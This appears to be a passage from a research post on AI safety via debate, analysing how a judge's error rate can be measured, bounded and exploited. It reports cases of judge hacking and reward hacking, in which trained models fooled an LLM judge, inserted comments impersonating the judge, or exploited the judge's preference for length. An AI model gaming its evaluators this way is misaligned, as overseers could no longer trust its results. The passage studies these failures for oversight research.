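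These may be a large share of useful claims. UK AISI expects most practical computations to contain at least one step where a mistake invalidates everything after it, such as the initial interpretation of the problem. The contract with 1,000 passages and one reader for each has the same weakness, because a single changed answer reverses the result.

A majority vote among 101 readers per passage adds some robustness. Reversing the verdict on one passage then takes 51 changed answers out of 101,000, or about 0.05 percent. A spot check takes about 4,000 readings, far fewer than 101,000 but four times as many as one person needs to read the whole contract. Adding more readers doesn't reduce the 4,000, because reversing a verdict still takes about half of that passage's readings.

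The judge's error rate can still vary when the procedure is fixed in advance, because the AI system writes the passages. It can fill the contract with clauses that readers misunderstand, just as the debater in the caffeine example chose a flawed study plan.

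## On which distribution of questions must the judge's error be measured?

The rejection protocol allows the judge to be wrong on a share ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ, so its guarantee depends on what μ is. Irving discusses two candidates, the *natural distribution* of questions that people ordinarily face and the *induced distribution* of leaf questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. The outcome of a debate depends on the induced distribution, although most evidence about human accuracy comes from the natural one.

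Suppose an engineer has answered her colleagues' questions about the company's software for a year and was right 99 percent of the time. They ask what the login service does or why a test fails. A debater might ask how the date library treats 30 December 2011 in Samoa, a day the country skipped when it moved across the International Date Line. Even if she consistently gets such questions wrong, her record barely changes because her colleagues hardly ever ask them, but debaters who benefit from her mistake can ask them every time. Irving warns that training could concentrate debates on an "alien" set of questions, most of which fall within the small share that people get wrong.

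*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives another reason to distrust the natural record. It predicts that AI agents will make errors unlike human mistakes, and reviewers have had little practice catching such errors.

A developer can observe the induced distribution by running the trained debaters and recording every leaf question they reach. Nobody has a comparable list for the natural distribution, and questions from colleagues, search engines and exams would each give a different μ. With either distribution, someone still has to measure how often the judge is right.

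### How far can debaters multiply the judge's error?

A low natural error rate does limit the induced one if debaters can't make any question much more common than it naturally is. Let μ(z) be the natural frequency of a question z, ν(z) its induced frequency, and e(z) the probability that the judge gets it wrong. Let C be the largest value of ν(z)/μ(z) over all questions. Then ν(z) is at most C · μ(z) for every z, so

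induced error = Σ ν(z) · e(z) ≤ C · Σ μ(z) · e(z) = C × natural error.

C is the largest factor by which the debaters over-represent any question. It is at least 1, because both sets of frequencies add up to 1.

Suppose there are a million equally common questions and the judge always gets the same 10,000 wrong, an error rate of 1 percent. If debaters at most double the frequency of any question, the judge is wrong in at most 2 percent of debates. If they bring only the misjudged questions, each equally often, those questions come up 100 times as often as they naturally would, and the judge is always wrong.

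| How the debaters choose leaf questions | C | Highest possible induced error |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the million | 1 | 1% |
| Freely, but at most doubling any frequency | 2 | 2% |
| At random from the 100,000 they like best | 10 | 10% |
| At random from the 10,000 misjudged ones | 100 | 100% |
| The same misjudged question every time | 1,000,000 | 100% |

The bound overstates the error that harmless debaters induce. If they always bring the same 1,000 questions and the judge answers those correctly, C is 1,000 and the induced error is zero. But a developer who knows only the natural error rate and C can't rule out the worst case, and once C reaches 100, the bound in this example doesn't rule out any error rate.

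A limit on C can also serve as a design rule. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one for AI agents in general. Her *quantilizer* ranks the actions in a trusted distribution, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from the top 10 percent instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Its expected harm is then at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, or 100 times if it picks from the top 1 percent, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports. The reason is the same as in the table's third row. Carey (2019), in *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves as a lemma that a quantilizer picking from the top share q selects no action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does.

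Carey also shows that such limits do not hold for a strategy that sometimes takes an action outside the trusted distribution, because nothing is known about the cost of that action. In a debate, every leaf question that people never ask has to count as a possible error. If such questions make up 5 percent of the induced distribution, they add 5 percentage points to the bound.

Limiting each choice in a debate is weaker than limiting the leaf. If a debater can at most double the chance of any sub-claim at each of five splits, the debater can still make a leaf up to 2^5 = 32 times as frequent. MIRI lists repeated games among the settings in which ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

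The protocols examined so far can tolerate little over-representation of questions. In prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and three splits, a judge error rate of 1 in 5,120 can add as many as 10 percentage points of wrong answers. A developer can't infer a rate that low from a natural error rate of 1 percent, whatever the value of C. If the natural rate were 1 in 51,200, the debaters could over-represent questions up to tenfold without pushing the judge's error rate above 1 in 5,120.

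### One debate or a million

C can be calculated for a single debate or for a whole stream of them, and the two values can be very different. Suppose a million pull requests come up for debate, and each debate always ends at a different one of the same million leaf questions as before. Over the stream, every question comes up equally often, so C is 1 and the judge is wrong in 1 percent of debates. But for any single pull request, the debate always ends at the same question, so C is a million, and for 10,000 of the pull requests the leaf verdict is wrong every time.

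A low induced error rate over the stream can therefore support a guarantee that holds on average, but not a guarantee for each pull request like the one Li and colleagues prove.

The developer could instead limit C within each debate, but then an honest debater couldn't use the question that matters either. With a limit of 2, only two in a million runs of a debate about one pull request could reach the question of which library version is running. Wei Dai's objection to the rejection protocol applies here too.

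### The mix of questions moves during training

A developer can sample the induced distribution at any point in training, but the next round of training changes it. If a debater wins by raising a question that the judge gets wrong, training makes that question more common.

The effect is easiest to measure with a single AI system and no opponent. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them for convincing another language model. This judge saw each solution but not the right answer, and it did not change during training, so any change in its error rate came from the solutions. A judge with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) accepted 26.5 percent of a smaller model's wrong solutions before training and 86 percent during steps 101 to 150. For a judge with 7 billion parameters,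 the share rose from 16 to 47 percent. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution that gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

The bound implies that the acceptance rate could rise from 26.5 to 86 percent only if some wrong solutions became at least 3.2 times as common among all wrong ones. In the runs with the smaller of these two judges, the rate had typically reached about 49 percent by step 17, so a measurement made before training was out of date almost immediately.

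An opponent can slow this drift. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics with a fixed, weaker judge. When the model trained without an opponent, the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. Each reward was the average of eight separate verdicts, which reduces random noise but not errors that the judge repeats. The model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained them by 30 percent of the way through training. When a second player criticized each solution, the judge stayed accurate for much longer.

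The critic could also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. The induced distribution had moved towards a different weakness that made the judge reject solutions instead of accepting them.

The post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a toy experiment that varies the pressure on the judge. The judge, a small neural network trained only on randomly chosen squares, classifies an image after seeing 4 of its 36 squares. An AI agent that sees the whole image names a class and chooses which squares to reveal. As the agent moved from choosing random squares to choosing the most persuasive ones, the share of images for which it named the right class fell on all six image sets, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points. When an opponent chose half of the squares,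 the share ended at most 4 points below its starting value.

Selected questions can also be easier than natural ones. The same post describes judges that kept training on the squares the players chose. On handwritten digits, such a judge was right 95.8 percent of the time with a single agent and 92.3 percent in one form of debate, compared with 60.6 percent for the original judge on random squares. But this training used the correct label for every image, and a developer who already has the correct answers doesn't need debate.

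### Freezing, re-measuring and restricting

The simplest remedy is to stop training the debaters and then measure the judge's error. If experts check about 23,600 leaf answers from the frozen debaters and find no error, the developer can be 99 percent confident that the judge errs in fewer than 1 in 5,120 debates. This bound holds as long as the debaters, the judge and the mix of top-level questions stay the same. Freezing the debaters therefore conflicts with the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues, which relies on continued training to keep up with new questions.

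The measurement also doesn't cover other opponents, which could lead the same honest debater to different leaf questions.

Each error rate measured during training applies only to the moment of measurement. To bound the error rate between measurements, the developer needs a limit on how fast the mix of questions can change. Suppose no training step can raise the frequency of any leaf question by more than 1 percent. Over 70 steps, frequencies could then roughly double, and so could the judge's error rate. A measured rate below 1 in 10,240 would therefore keep the rate below about 1 in 5,120 until the next measurement. Each measurement would take about 47,000 checked answers with no errors among them. If the developer waited 1,000 steps instead, the same limit would allow an increase by a factor of about 21,000.

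The developer would have to enforce that limit, because training won't necessarily stay within it. In Wang's runs with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the early rise implies that some wrong solutions became at least 3.5 percent more common per step, on average.

Restricting the questions is the only one of these remedies that covers opponents nobody has met yet, because a rule applies to every debater. In the strictest version, debaters may use only leaf questions from an approved list. If the list has 10,000 questions and experts confirm the judge's answer to each, the developer has directly verified that the judge is correct on every allowed question, and drift no longer matters. But a list written in advance won't include questions like which version of a library a particular server is running today. A limit on C is more flexible, but the developer has to know the natural frequency of each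 question to enforce it.

Restrictions on form are easier to impose but guarantee less. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words to keep the critic from dominating. They note that the limit also keeps the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, which might have helped the judge. A word limit removes one weakness that the developer already knows about but does not bound other kinds of error.

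### A program that corrects its own mistakes

For some mathematical problems, *random self-reduction* can turn average accuracy into accuracy on every question, even if an opponent chooses the question. It answers a question by asking several others, each of which looks random on its own, and combining their answers.

The standard example is the *permanent* of a matrix, a square table of numbers. To compute it, we choose one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all possible choices. For the matrix M with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 · 4 + 2 · 3 = 10. For a matrix with 20 rows, the sum has about 2.4 quintillion products, and no known method is fast for large matrices.

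Suppose a program computes permanents correctly for most matrices but always gets M wrong. All arithmetic is modulo a prime number, here 101, which means that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. Rao (2024), in *Lecture 17*, gives a short proof that the program can still be used to find the permanent of M:

1. Draw a matrix R of the same size with random entries, for example with rows (5, 1) and (2, 7).
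2. Ask the program for the permanents of M + R, M + 2R and M + 3R. They are 81, 226 and 445, which leave the remainders 81, 24 and 41.
3. Let f(x) be the permanent of M + xR. Each product contains two entries, so f is a polynomial of degree 2, and three values determine it.
4. Compute f(0), the permanent of M itself. For a polynomial of degree 2, f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). This gives 243 − 72 + 41 = 212, which leaves the remainder 10.

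The matrices M + xR lie on a line through M in a random direction. The last step, *interpolation*, recovers the value at M from the values at other points on that line, so the program never has to be run on M, the input it gets wrong.

Adding a random number modulo 101 to a fixed number gives every result from 0 to 100 with equal probability. Each of the three matrices is therefore uniformly random, whatever M is. Even an opponent who chooses the worst possible M cannot change the probability that any one query hits an error. In the over-representation bound, C is exactly 1 for each query.

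For a matrix with n rows, f has degree n, so the method needs n + 1 queries. If the program is wrong on at most 1/(3(n + 1)) of all matrices, the chance that it answers at least one query wrongly is at most 1/3. With 20 rows, this means 21 queries and an error rate of at most 1 in 63. For every matrix, the method then gives the right permanent with probability at least 2/3. Repeating it with 101 independently drawn matrices R and taking the most common result reduces the chance of a wrong answer to less than one in a thousand. Repetition works because each R produces new random queries, so the runs fail independently even though the program always errs on the same matrices.

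### What the method requires

The proof uses four properties of the permanent:

- Questions are points in a space where one can add and scale them, so that a line through a question exists.
- Along any line, the right answers follow a polynomial of low degree.
- The number system has more elements than the degree of the polynomial, so that there are enough points to query.
- The average error is small compared with 1 divided by the number of queries.

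Feigenbaum and Fortnow call this the "low-degree polynomial trick" in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, and trace it to work by Beaver and Feigenbaum and by Lipton. Their general definition of random self-reduction, which doesn't mention polynomials, requires that the distribution of each query depend only on the length of the original question, and that the answers to the queries determine the right answer to that question with probability at least 3/4.

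They also proved that many problems are unlikely to have this property. If a method that chooses all its queries in advance worked for an *NP-complete* problem, one of the hardest problems in NP, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy ranks problems by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in their formulas. If it collapsed, further alternations would add no power beyond a certain level. Most complexity theorists think a collapse is unlikely. *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2005) reaches the same conclusion for a broader class of methods. These methods only need to correct a program that is right on most questions from a distribution that a computer can sample.

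Neither result rules out methods that choose later queries based on earlier answers. But they make it doubtful that average accuracy can be converted into accuracy on every question for problems in general, including many with a precise mathematical definition.

The low-degree oracles of Chen and colleagues have the first two properties on the list, but human judgement lacks both. For example, nobody can add a random question to "Which version of the library runs in production?" and get another question that an engineer could answer.

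### Rephrasing the question or asking more people

Rewording a question and asking different people the same question are everyday methods that resemble random self-reduction.

The answers to rephrased questions are easy to combine because they should all agree. But the rephrased questions aren't a random sample of all questions. They all concern the same library on the same server, so an engineer who trusts outdated documentation gets them all wrong. Asking her random questions about other software would usually avoid this misconception, but we couldn't use her answers to work out which version is running. Random self-reduction works for the permanent because each query is random, yet the answers together determine the permanent.

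Rephrasing does help with errors that depend on the wording. If the protocol draws several wordings at random, these errors are independent from one draw to the next, and a majority vote reduces them. The protocol has to make the draw itself, because a debater would choose the wordings that the engineer misreads.

Asking several people the same question can't correct an error that most of them share. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that even trained judges are prone to mistakes in statistical reasoning and to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears.

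In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested panels of human judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. With weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. The 65.3 percent is an average over the test questions, and it would be the same whether the remaining errors were spread evenly or nearly every panel failed on the same third of the questions. In the second case, a debater who knew which questions those were could defeat almost any panel.

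## Which of these assumptions could an experiment test?

In his post on systematic human error, Irving wanted assumptions about people to be "verifiable via experiment", among other things. Experiments can verify some of the assumptions behind the debate theorems, and we can estimate the effort required with simple arithmetic. Other assumptions can be refuted by an experiment but not verified. A few are about the debate procedure, so a computer can settle them without human participants.

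### One wrong answer is enough to refute

A single leaf question that a debater can reach and the judge gets wrong disproves the assumption that the judge is correct on every question. A developer can test the assumption by training a model, or paying people, to search for such a question. A find counts only if the developer can show the right answer, for example by running the disputed line of code. The search doesn't require an answer key for the other questions.

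An experiment can confirm that the judge is correct on every question only by testing every question. Suppose the debaters may use 10,000 leaf questions and the judge gets one of them wrong. A random sample of 3,000 misses that question 70 percent of the time, and the developer would have to test 9,500 for a 95 percent chance of including it. The tree with five splits into 99 papers has about 9.5 billion leaves, and debaters can also write questions that nobody has listed.

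A failed search for the judge's errors can only bound the searcher's success rate. If 300 independent attempts by one frozen model all fail, its chance of success per attempt is probably below 1 percent. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 300 about 74 percent of the time, yet in 5,000 attempts it would almost certainly find an error. Training can involve far more attempts than that, and a stronger model may find errors that this one never would.

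### What a small error rate costs

Average error is easier to test, because we can estimate it from a random sample of questions. If the judge errs on a share p of the questions, the chance of seeing no error in N independent trials is (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/N. So N trials without an error rule out any error rate above about 3/N with 95 percent confidence.

| Error rate to rule out | Protocol that needs it | Trials, all without error | Time at one minute each |
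|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None (a round figure for comparison) | 300 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,024 | Li and colleagues' protocol, ρ = 4, five splits | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 5,120 | Prover-estimator debate, ρ = 4, three splits | 15,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | The original prover-estimator preprint, depth 2 | 30 million | 250 working years |

For 99 percent confidence, the numbers grow by about half.

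These are the smallest samples that could work, and a judge fails the test if it makes a single error. A judge whose true error rate is half the limit would pass only 22 percent of the time. To give that judge an 80 percent chance of passing at the 1 in 1,024 limit, the developer must use about 20,000 questions instead of 3,000 and allow up to 12 errors.

Retesting after a failure also weakens the test. A judge exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing one test but a 64 percent chance of passing at least one of 20 separate tests. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities and tracking the result with a *confidence sequence*, an interval that stays valid however often someone checks it. The trials must also be independent, so 300 answers from one engineer about one program provide less evidence than 300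 from many engineers about many programs.

AI models could answer 30 million questions cheaply, but their error rate would be a poor substitute for a person's. Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgments through debate, while weaker AI models did not.

### Asking again, and asking someone else

To separate fresh errors from persistent ones, the judge answers each question twice, some time apart and without seeing the earlier answer. Let e be the share of wrong answers, and b the share of questions that the judge gets wrong both times. If all errors are fresh and equally likely on every question, b equals e². If all of them are persistent, b equals e. For a judge who always misses a share s of the questions and errs at random on the rest,

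s = (b − e²) / (1 − 2e + b).

If a judge answers every question twice, independently, it might err on 10 percent of answers and get both answers wrong on 4 percent of questions. Assuming that it always errs on some questions and errs at a single fixed rate on the rest, it always errs on 3.6 percent of questions and errs 6.7 percent of the time on the others. Real questions don't divide so neatly, since there may be some that a judge gets wrong 60 percent of the time. Collecting a third and fourth answer to each question would show how well the formula fits.

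To show that persistent errors affect fewer than 1 in 1,024 questions, an experiment needs 3,000 questions, and the majority of the judge's repeated answers must be right on every one. If fresh noise makes 10 percent of answers wrong, 13 answers per question are enough, or 39,000 in all. Repeating a question only when the judge's first answer is wrong reduces the total to about 6,600, but it misses questions that the judge usually gets wrong and happened to get right the first time.

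Other people then answer the questions that the first judge persistently misses, which shows whether a panel would remove the error. They must answer independently, as in *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), where panel members judging computer code first vote without seeing one another's answers or the results of running the code.

An experimenter can measure fresh noise, meaning errors that occur independently each time the judge is asked, without knowing the right answers. If the judge is asked the same yes-or-no question twice and gives different answers, one of them must be wrong. With 10 percent fresh noise on every question, the two answers differ 18 percent of the time. A judge with a persistent error gives the same answer twice, as does a judge who knows the answer, so only someone who knows the truth can tell the two apart.

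### What if there is no answer key?

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could verify ε, the judge's error rate in the rejection protocol, when many of the questions we want people to answer have no source of true answers. Every sample size in the table above depends on such a source.

The objection is weaker for leaf questions than for top-level questions, because decomposition is meant to produce small questions. Some of these have answers that can be looked up, such as which library version a server is running. But debates about safety research will probably end at many questions that can't be settled this way, such as whether an experiment is relevant to whether an AI agent is scheming.

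Irving replied that in some cases more resources produce more accurate answers, for instance when a team of experts has plenty of time. Comparing the ordinary judge's answers with the team's gives some information about ε if the developer also knows the distribution μ, which Irving considers hard.

Comparing a judge's answers with a team's measures how often the two disagree. If they disagree on a share D of the questions, and the team is wrong on a share r, then the judge's error rate lies between D − r and D + r. So comparison with a team that errs once in 500 questions can't show that a judge errs less than once in 1,024, even if the two never disagree.

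*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) studies AI judges that developers calibrate against fallible human labels. It gives a correction for known human error rates, but the correction assumes that human and AI errors are independent given the true answer. Suppose a judge is wrong on 3 percent of yes-or-no questions, an expert team is wrong on 1 percent, and the judge makes every mistake the team makes. The judge and the team then disagree on 2 percent of questions. A correction that assumes independence lowers the estimate of the judge's error rate to 1 percent, which is further from the true 3 percent than the uncorrected 2 percent.

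People who evaluate AI systems already use costlier judgements in this way. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few labels from an expensive source, such as a human expert, with many more from an AI judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) has people check a random 5 to 15 percent of the items, or about 500 to 1,500 labels. Its estimates stayed valid in a test where all the AI judges failed together on about 8 percent of the items, because their validity depends on the random human checks.

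Both methods treat the human label as correct. They would help test one of the two claims Buhl and colleagues want to establish about the judge, that a simulated judge has a bounded systematic error compared with the people it imitates. The other claim is that those people have a bounded systematic error compared with reality, and testing it requires a reference more accurate than their labels.

Irving also suggests setting ε about as high as it can go while the system remains useful. In the rejection protocol, a larger ε protects against more judge errors but lets a dishonest debater overturn more true claims. The developer would raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, such as safety research, and then lower it a little. Irving admits this option "isn't amazing", but expects to use it for many safety parameters.

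An experiment can find the largest ε that the developer can accept, since it only has to measure how much useful work gets through at each setting. The experiment does not show whether the judge's actual error rate is below that value, and if the rate is higher, the guarantee does not hold.

### Borrowing an answer key from other questions

The developer can also test the judge on questions with known answers and extrapolate to other questions. Code is a convenient source of such questions. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* gets its reference answers without human labels by running each program on an extended set of inputs, and the judges see none of the results. These reference answers can also be wrong, because the tests miss bugs that appear only on other inputs.

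A judge's error rate can also be measured with specialists who each know only their own field, as in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025). Suppose one of four services caused an outage. An engineer who maintains one of them can often say that it wasn't the cause. If the developer chooses the engineer at random, the service ruled out is equally likely to be any of the three that didn't cause the outage. A judge who blames the wrong service will therefore blame the one ruled out a third of the time. Tripling the share of exclusions that match the judge's answer gives the judge's error rate. Showing that this rate is below 1 percent takes about 900 exclusions without a match, three times as many as with full answers. The method assumes that the engineers are right about their own services.

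Extrapolation needs a reason to think that the judge does equally well on questions without a key. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* explains that extrapolation often fails because a judge's error rate can depend on the material it reads, so a rate measured on one AI agent's work need not hold for another's. The paper recommends correcting for a judge's errors only where the calibration data cover the new material, and otherwise reporting a set of possible values. If the judge errs on 0.1 percent of the covered questions, and 20 percent of the leaf questions in use are of kinds that the key doesn't cover, the overall error rate could be anything from 0.08 to 20.08 percent.

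An experimenter can test the extrapolation by holding back a whole subject, for example by predicting the judge's error rate in chemistry from results in code and mathematics, then checking the prediction against a chemistry answer key. Several successes would be encouraging, but this test can only include subjects that have answer keys. People learn from finding out that they were wrong, so they may well make more errors on subjects where nobody discovers their mistakes.

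Buhl and colleagues warn that the results of their proposed trial debates in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. In subjects without an answer key, they suggest checking whether judges show known biases, but this would miss unknown ones. They also say it is hard to decide how low systematic error must be. The theorems help with this because each implies a limit, such as the 1 in 5,120 above.

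The proportion of false claims also matters. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems, points out that people who audit AI systems may see data that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay attentive. Planting an error in every second item saves an experimenter a lot of time, but the judges will probably be more alert than they would be in a real audit.

### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

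Voting helps only to the extent that errors don't coincide, and a test with several judges and a common answer key can measure how often they do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine AI judges and about 1,000 items. The average correlation φ between two judges' errors was 0.39. A panel of k judges is then worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes, which is 2.18 for these nine. As k grows, the value approaches 1/φ, so even a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items, where independence predicts less than one. *SLMJury* (2026) has the same relation in another form, as the variance of a panel's error.

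A thousand questions are enough to expose strong correlation, but backing each judgement with many pieces of evidence requires much more than the absence of strong correlation. In the example from the original prover-estimator preprint, each piece must mislead the judge at most once in 20 million times, whatever the other pieces show.

Even a weak correlation between pieces of evidence can make a majority vote much less reliable. Suppose each of 101 pieces of evidence independently misleads the judge 10 percent of the time, except in one case per 1,000, when a shared source makes all of them misleading. The correlation between any two pieces is then below 0.01, and a test of one pair on 1,000 cases couldn't distinguish it from zero. Yet the majority is wrong about once in 1,000 cases, whereas with full independence it would be wrong less than once in 10²⁰.

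An experimenter could test the preprint's condition directly only by collecting cases in which some pieces of evidence mislead and checking whether the next piece does too. Such cases are rarer when the evidence is more reliable, which makes this part of the assumption harder to test. If the pieces are as reliable as the condition requires, two given pieces mislead together less than once in 400 trillion cases.

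Measuring the vote itself is more practical. If the majority is right in all of 3,000 cases with known answers, its error rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, however the individual errors are related. With 101 pieces of evidence per case, this takes about 303,000 judgements. The result applies only to cases like those in the test. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists reasons to expect correlated errors in automated safety research, where studies share methods, AI agents share weights and training data, and human researchers share biases. It warns that modelling these correlations wrongly could make an overall safety assessment catastrophically flawed.

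### Assumptions that a computer can check

Sensitivity depends on the agreed rule and the debater's stated answers, so computing it requires no human judgement. For an unfamiliar rule with ten sub-claims, a computer can go through all 1,024 combinations of answers and solve the linear program of Li and colleagues. They also show that if a computation tolerates a share ε of wrong answers, its sensitivity is at most 1/ε, so a computed sensitivity of 50 rules out any tolerance above 2 percent.

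A person has to judge whether a split is valid, because the computer can't, and the sample sizes for average error apply to this judgement too. The calculation also doesn't show how common stable arguments are. To estimate that, a developer could have debaters split 300 typical questions and compute the sensitivity of each tree. If 240 trees stay within the limit, then probably between 75 and 84 percent of trees for questions of this type would.

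If a person weighs the evidence without a written rule, the argument's stability can't be computed. UK AISI accepts that researchers may not be able to prove stability for their algorithms, and asks for experiments that test the effects of small perturbations on human participants. For example, two similar groups could read the same argument, with a few sub-claims reversed for one group. If the groups reach different conclusions, the argument is sensitive to at least those reversals. If they agree, the experiment has shown stability only under the reversals tested.

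Any perturbation of people's answers gives a lower bound on K, the Lipschitz constant in doubly-efficient debate. In the contract procedure with 1,000 passages and one reader for each, an error rate of 0.1 percent lowers a flawless contract's chance of approval from 100 percent to 37 percent, so K is at least 0.63/0.001, or about 630. If a simulation uses an error rate of 0.01 percent instead, the chance of approval is 90.5 percent and the lower bound rises to about 950.

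Simulation can't give an upper bound on K, because an untried perturbation might do more damage, but a short argument can. The procedure asks 1,000 questions, so the chance that any answer differs is at most 1,000 times the largest change on a single question, and K is at most 1,000. With the lower bound of 950 from simulation, this places K between 950 and 1,000 without any human answers.

### A guarantee stated in error rates per check

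The guarantee in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, from September 2026, uses a standard of truth separate from the human's answers and depends on two rates. A person reviews a claim by one AI system through a series of checks. In each check, q is an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly, and c is a lower bound on the chance that the person does so. A false claim then passes a check with probability at most

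1 − c(1 − q).

The person rejects the claim at the first failed check and accepts it once the product of these bounds over all passed checks falls to a chosen limit, such as 5 percent. The probability of accepting a false claim stays below that limit, even if the AI system adapts its replies to earlier checks. A true claim must also pass every check to be accepted, so if the AI system always replies adequately, the chance of acceptance after n checks is at least cⁿ.

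The value of q follows from the design of the check, so finding it requires no data. In one example from the paper, the AI system states the product of two large matrices, and the person multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes this check with probability at most one half.

Only c requires an experiment, and a rough estimate of it is enough. The following table uses five matrix checks.

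| How often the person carries out a check correctly | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.3% | 95% |
| 90% | 5.0% | 59% |
| 50% | 24% | 3% |

If the person errs 10 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, the protection against false claims hardly changes. Thirty checks without a mistake would support an error rate below 10 percent, compared with the 15,000 questions for prover-estimator debate. Even if an AI system could confuse the person half of the time, 11 checks would bring the chance of accepting a false claim below 5 percent. The guarantee holds despite these errors because the person checks points drawn at random, so a liar can't steer the review towards the one point that the person will misjudge.

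The design of the check matters more than the person's accuracy. The paper also considers a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements. Checking one at random has only a 1 in 100 chance of exposing a faulty schedule. With c = 90 percent, the person needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5 percent limit, and a correct schedule would have almost no chance of passing that many. Anyone can calculate this before recruiting participants.

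c still differs from what an experiment can measure, because the bound has to hold after every possible exchange, including one in which the AI system's reply is accurate but laid out so that the person is likely to make a mistake. The paper states that a success rate averaged over participants, rounds or tasks is not evidence for such a bound. This is a milder form of the problem with assuming correctness on every question, since the worst case may now be as bad as 50 percent.

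The paper's simulations involved no people, so it proposes a study with human participants. They would review matched claims in a single overall check, in small checks with all the evidence supplied at the start, or in small checks with evidence on request. The researchers would randomly assign people to these methods within each level of expertise and give every group the same tools and total time. They would record which checks participants chose, what evidence participants received, whether they used it correctly and why they stopped. If participants using one method accepted none of about 60 false claims, that would be enough to show that the method accepts fewer than 5 percent of false claims. The study would also need a similar number of true claims to measure wrongful rejections.

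### Tests, sample sizes and what they leave open

Sample sizes in this table are for 95 percent confidence.

| Assumption | Test | Sample size | What would remain assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge is right on every leaf question | Search for a question that the judge gets wrong | One verified error refutes it, and only a test of every question confirms it | No other searcher would succeed |
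| Average error is below a limit | Random leaf questions with known answers | 300 for 1%, 3,000 for 1 in 1,024, 30 million for 1 in 10 million | The mix of questions stays the same, and the answer key is right |
| Average error is below a limit, with no answer key | Compare the judge with a costlier reference | At least as many as with a key | The reference errs less often than the limit and doesn't share the judge's mistakes |
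| Persistent errors are below 1 in 1,024 | Ask the same judge again, then other people | 3,000 questions with 13 answers each, if fresh noise is 10% | The mix of questions stays the same, and the answer key is right |
| Errors are independent | Blind answers from several judges to the same questions | About 1,000 questions expose strong correlation, but no feasible number shows the independence that voting over evidence needs | Errors don't coincide in rare cases |
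| Sensitivity is at most ρ | Solve a linear program | No judgements | Every split is valid, and enough important questions have stable arguments |
| The Lipschitz constant is at most K | Perturb simulated answers for a lower bound, and analyse the procedure for an upper bound | No judgements | Nothing, if the analysis gives a small enough bound |
| A person carries out each check correctly with probability c | Observe people doing the checks | 30 checks for an error rate below 10%, 300 for 1% | The rate holds for every reply that an AI system could give |

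## What have experiments with judges measured so far?

Most experiments on debate record only whether the judge picked the right answer after reading the whole exchange. In two recent studies, human judges picked the wrong answer in 30 and 42 percent of debates, while the protocols with ρ = 4 tolerate an error on roughly one leaf question in 1,024 or 5,120. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies counted wrong final verdicts and the protocols limit wrong answers to leaf questions. The studies that come closest to measuring leaf error don't include debates.

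### Stories that only the debaters have read

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes the usual design. Two debaters argue about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge hasn't read, and they can show the judge certified quotations from it. Researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right half of the time. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy in both cases.

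Michael and colleagues ran this experiment with human judges in 2023. Kenton and colleagues report that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as debaters and found that people judged more accurately than AI models under every protocol. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained the debaters, after an earlier attempt at training had brought no significant gain.

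In this design, a certified quotation serves as the leaf check and is always genuine, so accuracy depends largely on how well the debaters find and present the decisive passage. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested AI judges in 2024 on tasks where the debaters had no such private information. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly on those tasks.

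### People who already hold a belief

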